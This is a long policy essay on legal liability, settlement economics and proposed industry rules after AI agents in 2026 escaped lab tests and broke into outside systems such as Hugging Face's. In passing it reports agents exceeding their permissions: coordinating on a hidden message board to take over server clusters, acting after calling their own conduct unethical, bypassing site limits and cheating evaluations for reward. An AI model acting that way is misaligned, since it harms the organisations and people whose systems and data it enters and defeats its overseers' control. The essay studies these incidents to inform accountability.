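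Police departments and public universities have less influence than a state but more than a volunteer project. Philadelphia's police could get a meeting and national press coverage because a false murder tip is easy to understand and everyone knows who the police are. A code library that closes its sign-ups for four days attracts less sympathy, though many more people may depend on it.

Weak outsiders do share one benefit that strong ones help bring about, which is tighter limits on agents' internet access. OpenAI told Australia that it had blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, so models there now read stored copies of web pages. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. If these controls hold, they protect RubyGems as much as Medicare, without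 RubyGems having to ask. They don't pay for the work its team did in May, and they apply only to agents that labs are training or testing, not to the far larger number that customers run on the live internet.

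## September to December 2026: lawsuits and investigations without a precedent

No court had decided a case similar to the 2026 break-ins, so the victims had no earlier award to refer to and the labs could not be sure of their own legal position. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. The first lawsuit came at the end of September, when several official investigations were already under way. None of these proceedings appears to have produced a ruling on that question by early December.

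### How a precedent helps people settle

Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, examined how the rules that courts apply affect divorcing couples who never ask a court to settle a dispute. Probably fewer than 10% of American divorces at the time involved a dispute that went before a judge, but couples who settled still bargained over what a judge might otherwise order. Mnookin and Kornhauser therefore saw divorce law mainly as a framework within which couples make their own agreements.

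A standard calculation from the economics of lawsuits shows why it helps to know what a court would do. Suppose an agent has done harm for which a court would award either $100 million or nothing, and a trial would cost each side $5 million. The victim thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, so it expects to gain $60 million minus its costs and will accept no less than $55 million. The firm puts the victim's chance at 10%, so it expects to lose $10 million plus its costs and will offer no more than $15 million. No sum satisfies both, and the victim must either sue or give up.

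Now suppose a court decides a similar case and both sides read the judgment. The victim lowers its estimate to 35% and the firm raises its estimate to 30%. The victim will accept as little as $30 million and the firm will pay up to $35 million, so they can settle for any sum in between and save the $10 million a trial would cost them.

In general, they can settle if

(p − q) × J ≤ C

Here p and q are the victim's and the firm's estimates of the victim's chance of winning, J is the award and C is the two sides' combined trial costs. With $100 million at stake and costs of $10 million, the two sides can settle only if their estimates differ by at most ten percentage points. With $10 million at stake and the same costs, they could settle however much they disagreed. A missing precedent is therefore a greater obstacle to settling large claims than small ones, which may be one reason ranchers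 could manage without knowing the law.

Uncertainty does not always prevent a settlement, because both sides may be pessimistic.

| Situation | Victim's estimate | Firm's estimate | Least the victim will accept | Most the firm will pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precedent, both sides hopeful | 60% | 10% | $55 million | $15 million |
| No precedent, both sides fearful | 10% | 60% | $5 million | $65 million |
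| After a precedent | 35% | 30% | $30 million | $35 million |

Two fearful parties could agree on anything from $5 million to $65 million. The amount depends on bargaining strength, and a small company that needs money this month might take $5 million. After the precedent, it would hold out for at least $30 million. A precedent can therefore protect the weaker party as well as make agreement more likely, but only if that party can raise the $5 million it needs to make its threat to sue believable.

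A precedent clarifies the law, not the facts of a dispute. In the Hugging Face case, the reports of 26 August gave both companies many of the same facts, but neither company could use the reports to determine what a court would award.

Landes and Posner's *Legal Precedent* treats past judgments as a stock of capital that supplies information and loses value as unforeseen conditions arise. Existing hacking judgments concern human hackers, so they have lost much of their value for cases about agents. A trial would add to the stock, but the two parties would pay for it and every later victim and lab would benefit. If Hugging Face had sued, RubyGems could have used the judgment for free. Each victim therefore has a reason to wait for another to sue first. A private settlement, like an unexplained ruling in the diamond trade, adds nothing that others can use.

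### The first lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that OpenAI's agents had not attacked, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September, together with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. Constantin cites CNBC's view that this appears to be the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. Hugging Face is not a party. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action, which he attributed to "structural reasons".

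LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. It says OpenAI knowingly entered Hugging Face's computers without permission or caused its agents to do so, took data from them and introduced malicious code. But only someone who owns or leases the computers, programs or data can claim damages under that Act. LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets others challenge a business practice that is unfair or that breaks another law. Private parties who sue under this law can get an injunction but not damages, and LASST has not asked for damages.

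Most of LASST's evidence came from OpenAI's technical report and METR's review. According to the complaint, about 1,200 agents used the hidden message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several clusters of servers. LASST also quotes METR's finding that some agents called their own conduct "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning.

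LASST will struggle to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. According to Lotz, it alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness roughly means believing that something is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in late May, and the company restarted its hacking tests in July after taking the compromised library offline for two days. But nothing published shows that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening, or took steps to avoid finding out. LASST could reply that OpenAI knew its agents were likely to break into somebody's computers, even if it did not know whose. That argument would be stronger against a lab that ran such a test after July.

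LASST must also show that it has standing, the right to bring the case. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private claimant must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the break-in, and that it has given three such briefings. In 2023, in the California Medical Association's case against the insurer Aetna, California's Supreme Court accepted that staff time can count as such a loss if the organisation spent it countering a practice that threatened its mission, and not preparing its lawsuit. The ruling helps LASST, but OpenAI could answer that a group devoted to safe technology was doing its normal work when it briefed people about an AI accident. A judge who agreed could dismiss the case without deciding anything about agents.

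The injunction LASST wants would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, either directly or through agents it develops or uses. The law already forbids this, but a court could punish OpenAI for contempt if it disobeyed the injunction. Because of the word "knowingly", the injunction might not cover another accidental escape, the most likely kind. An order to cut tests off from the internet and monitor them would be easier to check and would probably prevent more harm. Whitmer told Lotz he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI.

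OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the break-in "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit". No ruling appears to have been reported by early December. Even if LASST wins, the judgment will not bind other courts, because in California only published appellate decisions do. Lawyers might still revise their estimates after reading it. The suit could also reveal unpublished OpenAI documents, such as the instructions its staff gave the agents.

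### The defence that California removed

Under AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not defend itself by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously (California Civil Code, section 1714.46). Without this law, OpenAI might have argued that its agents, and not the company, did the hacking, since a defendant can sometimes escape liability when someone else's independent decision comes between its conduct and the harm.

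The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". A defendant may still present evidence about causation, the fault of others, and whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. The ban could be hard to apply, because a lab might use the same evidence to argue that its agent acted on its own, which is forbidden, or that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which is permitted.

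AB 316 also does not create a new claim, so a victim still has to prove every element of an existing one. Negligence requires a lack of ordinary care, which is already the rule in California, according to an analysis for the state Senate Judiciary Committee. The anti-hacking law requires knowledge. AB 316 helps LASST treat the agents' actions as OpenAI's, but it does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew about them.

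Legislators may not have been thinking mainly of break-ins. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's sponsor, spoke of AI that had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). LASST instead emphasises that lawmakers acted after warnings about AI escaping human control. The bill's wording is broad enough to cover both.

AB 316 affects settlements even before a court has applied it. A lab that had hoped to blame its AI must now assume the victim is more likely to win, so it will pay more to avoid a trial. A legislature can bring the two sides' estimates of the outcome closer together without waiting for anyone to sue. But the law applies only to civil cases, and it may not help a victim whose claim falls under another state's law.

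### Why criminal law fits badly

Federal prosecutors would probably begin with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Cohen and colleagues, who advise companies on such cases, see more scope for prosecution under another clause, which covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. They suggest that a lab could be reckless if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, disables the safeguards and leaves even a restricted route to the internet.

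That argument has a weak point because this clause requires intentional access, even when the damage is only reckless. Proof that OpenAI was reckless about its test would not show that it intended to enter Hugging Face's computers.

The two cases that Cohen and colleagues offer as guides would help the victim of an agent whose operator sent it into other people's computers, but they are much less useful to the victim of an agent that escaped from a test. In both cases, the defendant sent out the software on purpose, though without intending the damage. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, who had written a self-copying program to get into other people's machines. It spread through university, government and military computers and damaged them without further direction from him. In 2021 a federal court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update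 that the company had sent to its customers' cars and that had damaged one of them.

A prosecutor might instead treat the company as an accomplice to its AI. But aiding and abetting requires an intentional act to further the crime, done with the purpose of seeing it succeed, according to an article in Just Security. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit the crime. There is no evidence that OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face, and a court cannot convict software.

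Former prosecutors whom Tucker interviewed for the Associated Press in September emphasized different points. Michael Zweiback, a former head of the cybercrime section at the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, said that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was reckless in testing its agents. If an agent caused substantial damage, he said, the department would have to consider whether to make an example of the company. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, said that an agent's own intent would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Both may be right, since Zweiback was describing what a prosecutor might try after a serious accident and Raj an obstacle the prosecutor would then face. Sid Mody, another former cybercrime prosecutor, thought the law could develop in several directions.

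FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing in September that the issue was "the new frontier". He suggested that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes. None of the labs whose agents broke into other companies in 2026 would fit that description. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific, saying the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

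Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement in July, but by 24 September the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation of the labs, though one may be under way in secret. One commentator, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, wondered whether the explanation was criminal recklessness, uncharted law or "everybody just being nice about it". In June, President Trump had ordered prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies may now face criminal and civil exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. This seems too strong, because an order about priorities cannot change what prosecutors have to prove.

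Victims can also bring civil claims under the federal Act, but only if someone violated it, so they too would have to prove intent.

### Investigations by states, regulators and Congress

State attorneys general can often avoid the problem of standing. California's attorney general, for example, could sue OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost any money, and could seek civil penalties and an injunction.

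Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint relies on consumer protection law and describes ChatGPT's millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands of children under 13. On 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Such an order could prevent break-ins and would go much further than the one LASST wants, but a ruling on it might reveal little about what a lab owes a company that its agents have harmed.

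According to Bot Mutiny, CBS News and ABC News reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had confirmed it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and their staff to testify, so it could obtain evidence that the labs' victims could not get by asking.

The FTC's main power is over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. People whose private data was on a hacked server fit this test better than the company that owned the server. The commission often ends such cases with a published order that the accused company agrees to. Only that company has to obey the order, but lawyers for other companies read it as a guide to what the commission expects.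 An order might therefore give the labs a written standard for testing agents sooner than a court would, although no court would have decided whether the law required it.

Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation. Congress could also settle the question of liability by passing a law that removes it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed giving AI labs a "liability exemption", which he said they were asking for. Tucker compares the possible dispute to the one over Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

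In the example of the $100 million claim, a complete exemption would reduce the victim's chance of winning to zero. The victim would lose $5 million by suing, so the firm would have no legal reason to offer it anything. A victim such as Hugging Face could still put pressure on a lab through publicity and its importance to the industry, but RubyGems or a small charity would lose the threat of a lawsuit, the only thing that might have made a lab pay. An exemption limited to labs that report quickly and compensate their victims would be much easier to defend.

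It is also unclear how far the EU's AI Act applies to a model that only its developer uses. Its preamble excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. It is harder to say whether the Act covers a lab that keeps a powerful model, possibly its most capable, for its own staff and relies on it for months to write software. The preamble exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also states that the most capable models, classed as posing "systemic risk", should always be subject to the relevant duties. A lab whose internal model builds the products it sells would have a weak claim to the exemption. Until a regulator or court decides, though, such a lab could argue that it need not report a break-in.

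### What a lab should have to pay for

Scholars and commentators disagree about whether a lab should pay only when it was careless. Suppose a hacking test has a 6% chance of causing $100 million of harm to outsiders, and proper isolation costs $3 million and lowers the chance to 2%. Isolation then prevents an average of $4 million of harm for $3 million, so a court that weighs costs and benefits would find a lab negligent for skipping it. Under a rule that requires carelessness, a lab that did isolate the test would owe nothing if an agent escaped anyway. Victims would bear the remaining harm, which averages $2 million per test.

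Under strict liability, the lab would pay for that risk too. It would still isolate the test, since spending $3 million would save it $4 million in expected damages. But it would drop any test whose benefits did not cover the further $2 million in expected damages. The choice between the two rules therefore matters most for accidents at careful labs and for how many dangerous tests they run.

Negligence became easier to argue as knowledge of such accidents spread. On the Lawfare podcast, the law professor Peter Salib explained that training had rewarded the models for completing tasks, and that they were looking for ways to cheat on the evaluation. A developer has less excuse for being surprised by escape and theft if they are ways to get a reward. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* adds that OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting this behaviour. That would make it harder for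 the company to call the behaviour unforeseeable, though a general prediction would not prove that its precautions were inadequate.

A victim could prove negligence and still recover little. American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, with no injury or property damage, and the parties had no contract. A company that spends weeks replacing passwords and rebuilding servers may have that kind of loss, and it is unclear whether a court would treat altered data as damaged property.

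In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that the law should class advanced AI as an unusually dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, for which courts impose strict liability. Porcaro accepts that the data taken from Hugging Face was "fairly benign", but thinks worse outcomes are easy to imagine. Under the usual American test, an activity belongs in this class if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The break-ins of 2026 caused no known physical harm, so to apply strict liability a judge would have to extend the test or wait for an accident, such as one at a hospital or power company.

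The test also depends on what caused the accidents. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the lesson of the Hugging Face break-in is not that AI went rogue, and that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes. If ordinary mistakes caused the break-ins, reasonable care would have prevented them and the case for strict liability is weaker. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this explanation. In Irregular's tests, someone had left the internet connection open, and OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. If agents start to escape from tests that labs have isolated and monitored well, Porcaro's argument will be much stronger.

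The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes treating whatever an AI does as if the company that deployed it had done it, even where the law requires intent. If a court found that the AI had the necessary intent, it would hold the company responsible, even if nobody there shared that intent. OpenAI would then be treated as if it had hacked Hugging Face itself. The post argues that rules based on fault encourage companies to invest in "bureaucratic processes that render them blameless" rather than in reducing harm. Cohen and colleagues' advice to companies lends this some support. They recommend recording risk assessments and who approved each decision to weaken a safeguard, because such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. Keeping good records may also make staff think harder, but a company can fill in a form without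 making a test any safer.

The proposal resembles an old rule that employers must pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. But courts know how to judge an employee's intentions, whereas they would have to infer an agent's intentions largely from its written reasoning. If a lab had to pay more whenever its model wrote "this is unethical" before acting, it would have a reason to train the model not to write it. Researchers would then lose some of their best evidence about why agents misbehave. Strict liability that ignored intent would avoid this problem.

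From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive makes companies strictly liable for defective software they put on the market. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, for losses such as injury, damage to private property and the destruction of personal files, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it. It also would not cover a model that the lab had never released.

### Openness and the unwritten rule

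Labs can argue for keeping these disputes out of court because a company that expects a lawsuit will disclose less. The LASST case is some evidence for this. OpenAI invited outside reviewers and published a long account of its mistakes, and LASST then based its complaint largely on those reports. A lawyer at another lab could reasonably conclude that a shorter report would have been safer.

What the labs did next shows little sign that liability made them less open. Anthropic published its report on government websites on 9 October, ten days after LASST sued, and included the false murder tip that the police had not noticed. OpenAI already had good reason to fear a claim when it wrote its August report. Both companies had other motives, including questions from governments, so these cases do not prove that liability is harmless to openness, but they suggest that it matters less than other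 pressures. Labs also kept quiet when nobody had sued them, as Google did for seven weeks.

The law can reduce this conflict. American courts generally do not allow a claimant to use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, because that would discourage defendants from making them. A similar rule could stop a claimant from using a report that a lab made promptly as an admission of fault, while still allowing the claimant to demand the underlying records. If the rule also protected those records, the claimant might have no case.

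Each private settlement leaves the next victim as uncertain about the law as the last. Fiss (1984), in *Against Settlement*, argued that settlement is not generally preferable to judgment, because courts exist to interpret public values and bring practice into line with them as well as to resolve disputes. Issacharoff and Klonoff, in *The Public Value of Settlement*, reply that Fiss gives courts perhaps too much of this work. They are right about disputes where the rule is already clear and a trial would mostly waste money. But Fiss's argument is strong when no rule exists yet, as with break-ins by agents. Acting on it doesn't require banning settlements, since one published appeal decision would allow many later victims to settle privately on better terms.

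A large lab may be able to steer the first precedents in its favour by paying the victims with the strongest claims to settle and going to trial against those with the weakest. The law professor Marc Galanter described this advantage of frequent litigants in 1974. LASST is harder to pay off because it wants an injunction, not money, but its doubtful standing makes its case a risky basis for a rule.

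Official review of private settlements would probably do little for outsiders. In divorce, a judge can reject an agreement that is bad for the children, but Mnookin and Kornhauser cite an English study in which courts changed where the child lived in only 0.6% of uncontested cases. The parents had little reason to volunteer damaging information, and busy judges had no easy way to find it. A court reviewing a settlement between a lab and a hosting company would face the same difficulty if neither company wanted to mention the users whose data an agent had copied.

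Hugging Face is still the claimant best placed to get a useful precedent, because it owned the servers and would not have to argue over standing. It has about two years from the attack to sue under the federal hacking law and about three under California's. If Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face goes through on schedule, Nvidia will own the company before either deadline and will control whether it sues.

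## Late 2026: proposals for written rules between firms

AI firms can agree on rules before a court decides the first case. The New York diamond dealers agreed on theirs in advance by signing a promise to arbitrate. From August 2026, companies, researchers and governments proposed several sets of rules for harm by AI agents. Most dealt with how a lab should report an incident, and few dealt with who should pay for it.

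### Mediation with neutral experts

A mediator helps two sides reach an agreement but cannot impose one. JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents* recommends mediation for disputes like the one between OpenAI and Hugging Face. The article is partly an advertisement, since JAMS makes its money from mediation and arbitration and the article calls its own conclusion a "pitch".

Engineers from both companies would first meet neutral experts in technical sessions to agree on an account of the incident, without having to make trade secrets public. The companies would then sign enforceable commitments about how the lab tests its models and how soon it must notify another company whose systems its agents have entered. The commitments could also give a victim's security staff access to capable models during an attack, which Hugging Face lacked when safety filters blocked its analysis.

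A shared account makes settlement easier, because the two sides will disagree less about what a court would do. Signed commitments may also help with repeated incidents. If a lab promised to monitor every test and did not, the victim could sue for breach of contract without having to prove that a reasonable lab would have monitored the test.

JAMS accepts that mediation cannot replace a forensic investigation, the reports that regulators require or the rights of people who did not take part. It also takes seriously the objection that firms could settle quietly and the rest of the industry would learn nothing.

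The article warns that companies have a strong incentive to describe their own conduct favourably. Unlike a court, a mediator cannot order a company to hand over records, so the experts might see only what the lab chose to show them. A mediator also does not help a small company that cannot afford to sue.

Other written rules would go further.

| Written rule | Victims outside the industry | Unequal power | Repeated incidents | No precedent |
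|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Only if both companies invite them | Little help | Helps if the lab signs commitments | No help if the terms stay private |
| Notice by a deadline | They learn of the harm | Some help | Others can count the incidents | No help |
| Arbitration with published reasons | Helps if they can bring claims | Helps if the lab pays the fees | Awards can rise with each offence | Main repair |
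| Compensation fund | Main repair | The victim need not wait for money | Helps if repeat offenders pay more | No help |
| Insurance | Helps if the lab owes them money | Little help | Premiums can rise | No help |
| Registration of agents | They can find out whom to claim against | Little help | Links incidents to one lab | No help |

### Notice by a deadline

The most detailed proposal on notice came on 4 August from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia and Cisco. Its draft would create a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, to collect confidential incident reports and work out which safeguards keep failing. Hugging Face helped write the draft, according to The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

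Members would have to report any case in which an AI system got into another organisation's systems without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report some near misses, and keep prompts, traces and credentials as evidence. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the main deadlines:

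- notice to affected organisations as soon as possible
- a confidential report to the exchange within four business days
- a preliminary public report within 30 days, where appropriate
- an update on repairs within 90 days

Cybersecurity Dive adds a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible data exposure. The draft would also require members to report an incident even if their models had apparently mistaken the internet for a simulation, which was the explanation Anthropic gave in July.

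Anyone can check whether a lab met a deadline, as with the 90-day rule for software flaws. A 72-hour limit would have required OpenAI to email Services Australia by 15 August instead of 10 September. But a deadline that runs from discovery does nothing about an incident that the lab never looks for, which may be what happened at RubyGems. The rules would therefore also need to require labs to search for incidents.

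Existing laws leave gaps that voluntary rules could fill sooner than new legislation could. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, reports that California officials thought the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The brief recommends such investigations for serious incidents and reporting rules that cover near misses and models that a lab is still training, testing or using internally.

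A Frontier Model Forum brief published in May defines incident reporting as formal notice to a government body, so the victim might hear nothing unless that body passed the notice on.

On 16 September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what people intended. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company disclosed six incidents at the same time, including agents that had moved files onto the public internet without permission. This is useful evidence of openness, but a company can change its own framework whenever it likes.

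Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They were modelling it on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers were still unknown, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

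The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, reports that the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere had already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them, but its suspicion is reasonable because the companies most likely to cause harm would be writing the rules for reporting it. The public outlines of both schemes also leave out compensation.

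### Arbitrators who publish their reasons

An arbitrator, unlike a mediator, decides the case. To make up for the lack of precedent, arbitrators would have to publish their reasons, which the diamond club in New York did not do.

The system for disputes over internet domain names shows that this can be done. Since 1999, anyone who registers a .com address has had to accept arbitration if a trademark owner complains. The trademark owner has no contract with whoever registered the address, so the system is open to outsiders. Arbitrators usually decide within about two months and publish their reasons, and lawyers cite these decisions in later cases. The loser can still go to court.

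Labs could copy this by each signing a standing offer to arbitrate with anyone their agents harm. Victims should remain free to sue instead, because otherwise the labs would be fixing terms for people who never agreed to them. Published awards would help both sides predict the next award and settle without a hearing, though they would not bind a judge.

Arbitration can also reduce the advantage of the richer side. In a hypothetical case, a small company has lost $2 million and has a 40% chance of winning. Its claim is worth $800,000 on average, so it will not pay $5 million for a trial, and the lab knows this. If the lab pays the arbitrators and the company's own costs are $200,000, the company can credibly threaten to bring a claim.

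Domain name decisions are easier to enforce because the company that manages an address can transfer it to the winner. FINRA, which also runs arbitrations, can suspend a broker who does not pay an award. It publishes its awards, but its arbitrators normally explain them only if both sides ask. If the labs copied FINRA exactly, they could have many awards but few usable precedents.

### A fund for victims, and insurance

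A compensation fund would add a deposit to the inequality for diamond dealers. Each lab pays the deposit before anything goes wrong and forfeits it if it refuses to pay an award. If D is the deposit and V is now the yearly value of membership, a lab will pay an award R if

R ≤ D + q × V × d/(1 − d)

Suppose a lab has deposited $20 million, values membership at $5 million a year, and is certain to lose its membership if it refuses to pay. If d is 0.9, the lab will pay up to $65 million. It no longer matters whether the victim does business with the lab, so RubyGems would have the same claim as Hugging Face. A fund can also pay an advance within days, so a company short of cash doesn't have to accept a poor offer.

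Tanker owners made a similar promise to outsiders. In 1969, two years after the *Torrey Canyon* spilled oil off Cornwall, they agreed among themselves to pay governments for cleaning up spills. Oil companies added a second scheme in 1971. Both ended in 1997, when international treaties had largely replaced them. The owners probably hoped to avoid harsher laws, but the case shows that an industry can promise money to people who can offer it nothing in return.

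An insurer could make a lab more careful by charging less for safer tests. In the earlier example of a hacking test, isolation cost $3 million and prevented an average of $4 million of harm. An insurer that covered all the harm could offer a discount of up to $4 million for isolation, and the lab would gain by isolating the test if the discount were more than $3 million.

Liability insurance normally pays only what the insured company owes. If a victim cannot prove negligence, the insurer owes nothing, so insurance works best alongside a promise to pay awards without proof of fault. Insurers also dislike losses that happen at the same time. The fault in Irregular's tests affected four labs and could have produced claims against all of them at once. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies.

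### Registering agents

A victim needs to know whose agent did the damage before it can use any of these schemes. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a public register linking each agent to a person or company responsible for it, as states already require of corporations. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check its registration. If the agent broke the rules, the authorities could revoke its registration, which would work as an "off-switch" because nobody could lawfully do business with it.

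Labs could set up a private register sooner, but Hadfield points out that it can manage relations only among its members and the parties to a transaction. A police department that never joined would need a public register.

Hadfield is mainly concerned with agents that buy, sell and sign contracts. An agent that breaks into a system does not present its registration. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly with other people's credentials, so a check on those credentials would have pointed to the wrong person. Registration would help more with agents doing ordinary work, such as the one that filled in the Philadelphia tip form. Labs could also register the network addresses their agents use, but agents that send requests through another service, as some did through urlquery.net, would still be hard to trace.

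### What three older schemes achieved

Chemical companies in the United States adopted the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution, and largely assessed their own progress. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared emissions from members' and non-members' plants between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

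King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, since a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison cannot prove that membership itself slowed them down, but it doesn't support the idea that signing a code is enough. SAFE looks similar in one respect, because its drafters want it to focus on learning rather than enforcement. The ten principles for "responsible development" that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had signed by early December, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, look similar too. It is much harder to tell whether a company has broken a broad principle than whether it has missed a deadline.

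American nuclear operators did better. Within months of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected and graded every plant. The chief executives heard one another's grades at a private meeting each year. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees (1994) argues that this pressure changed how the companies ran their plants, because each knew that another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry.

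Rees also describes a case in which peer pressure was too weak. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. The institute then pressed the company's board for change, and the company's top managers left. Unlike the institute, the AI labs' planned authority would not have a regulator with comparable power behind it.

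AI labs have some of the same common interest as nuclear operators, since one summer's break-ins led governments to question the whole industry. But nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions and had little reason to fear one another, whereas an AI lab that reports its failures candidly may lose customers to a rival.

Aviation has the best-known confidential reporting system. In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing, but United had warned only its own pilots. When the Federal Aviation Administration then asked pilots to report such errors, many did not trust a regulator that could punish them. Since 1976 pilots have sent their reports to NASA, which removes the names.

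The FAA waives the fine for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, according to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026). The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and repeat offenders. The reporting system has received more than a million reports without leaking anyone's identity, according to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*. This shows that people trust the system, although the number of reports doesn't measure how many crashes it prevented.

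SAFE cites the aviation system as its model, but it would receive reports itself and offer no protection from penalties. GovAI suggests testing such protection. The aviation system's exclusion for accidents is a good guide to how far that protection should extend. A lab that promptly reports a near miss, such as the escapes that OpenAI's staff saw in late May, could safely be protected because no victim would lose a claim. The attack on Hugging Face corresponds to an accident, and protection for such an attack would come at the victim's expense. This distinction would also avoid much of the dispute over whether liability discourages disclosure.

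### One case, from detection to payment

A hypothetical scheme combines SAFE's deadlines with a fund and a tribunal. Ten labs have each deposited $20 million. One lab's agent, while collecting health statistics, breaks into a small company that takes bookings for dentists and copies the records of 10,000 patients. The break-in costs the company $2 million and each patient $500, for a total of $7 million. The company has never dealt with the lab.

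| Day | What happens | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, a Monday | The lab's monitoring finds the break-in, and staff preserve the records | None |
| 1 | The lab tells the company | None |
| 3 | The company warns its patients, with the lab's help | Lab pays for the letters |
| 4 | The lab sends a confidential report to the exchange | $100,000 for each day late |
| 10 | The fund pays the company an advance | $500,000 |
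| 30 | The lab publishes a preliminary report | None |
| 40 | Neutral experts question engineers from both companies | Lab pays the experts |
| 60 | Mediation settles new rules for testing but not compensation | None |
| 90 | An auditor checks the lab's repairs | Lab pays the auditor |
| 120 | Arbitrators make an award and publish their reasons, without trade secrets or patients' names | $2 million to the company, $5 million to patients |
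| 134 | The fund pays what remains of the award | $6.5 million |
| 150 | The lab repays the fund or loses its membership and deposit | $7 million |

The patients get their $500 because the arbitrators treat them as a group and use the company's records to find them. The next victim can read the award and ask for a similar sum.

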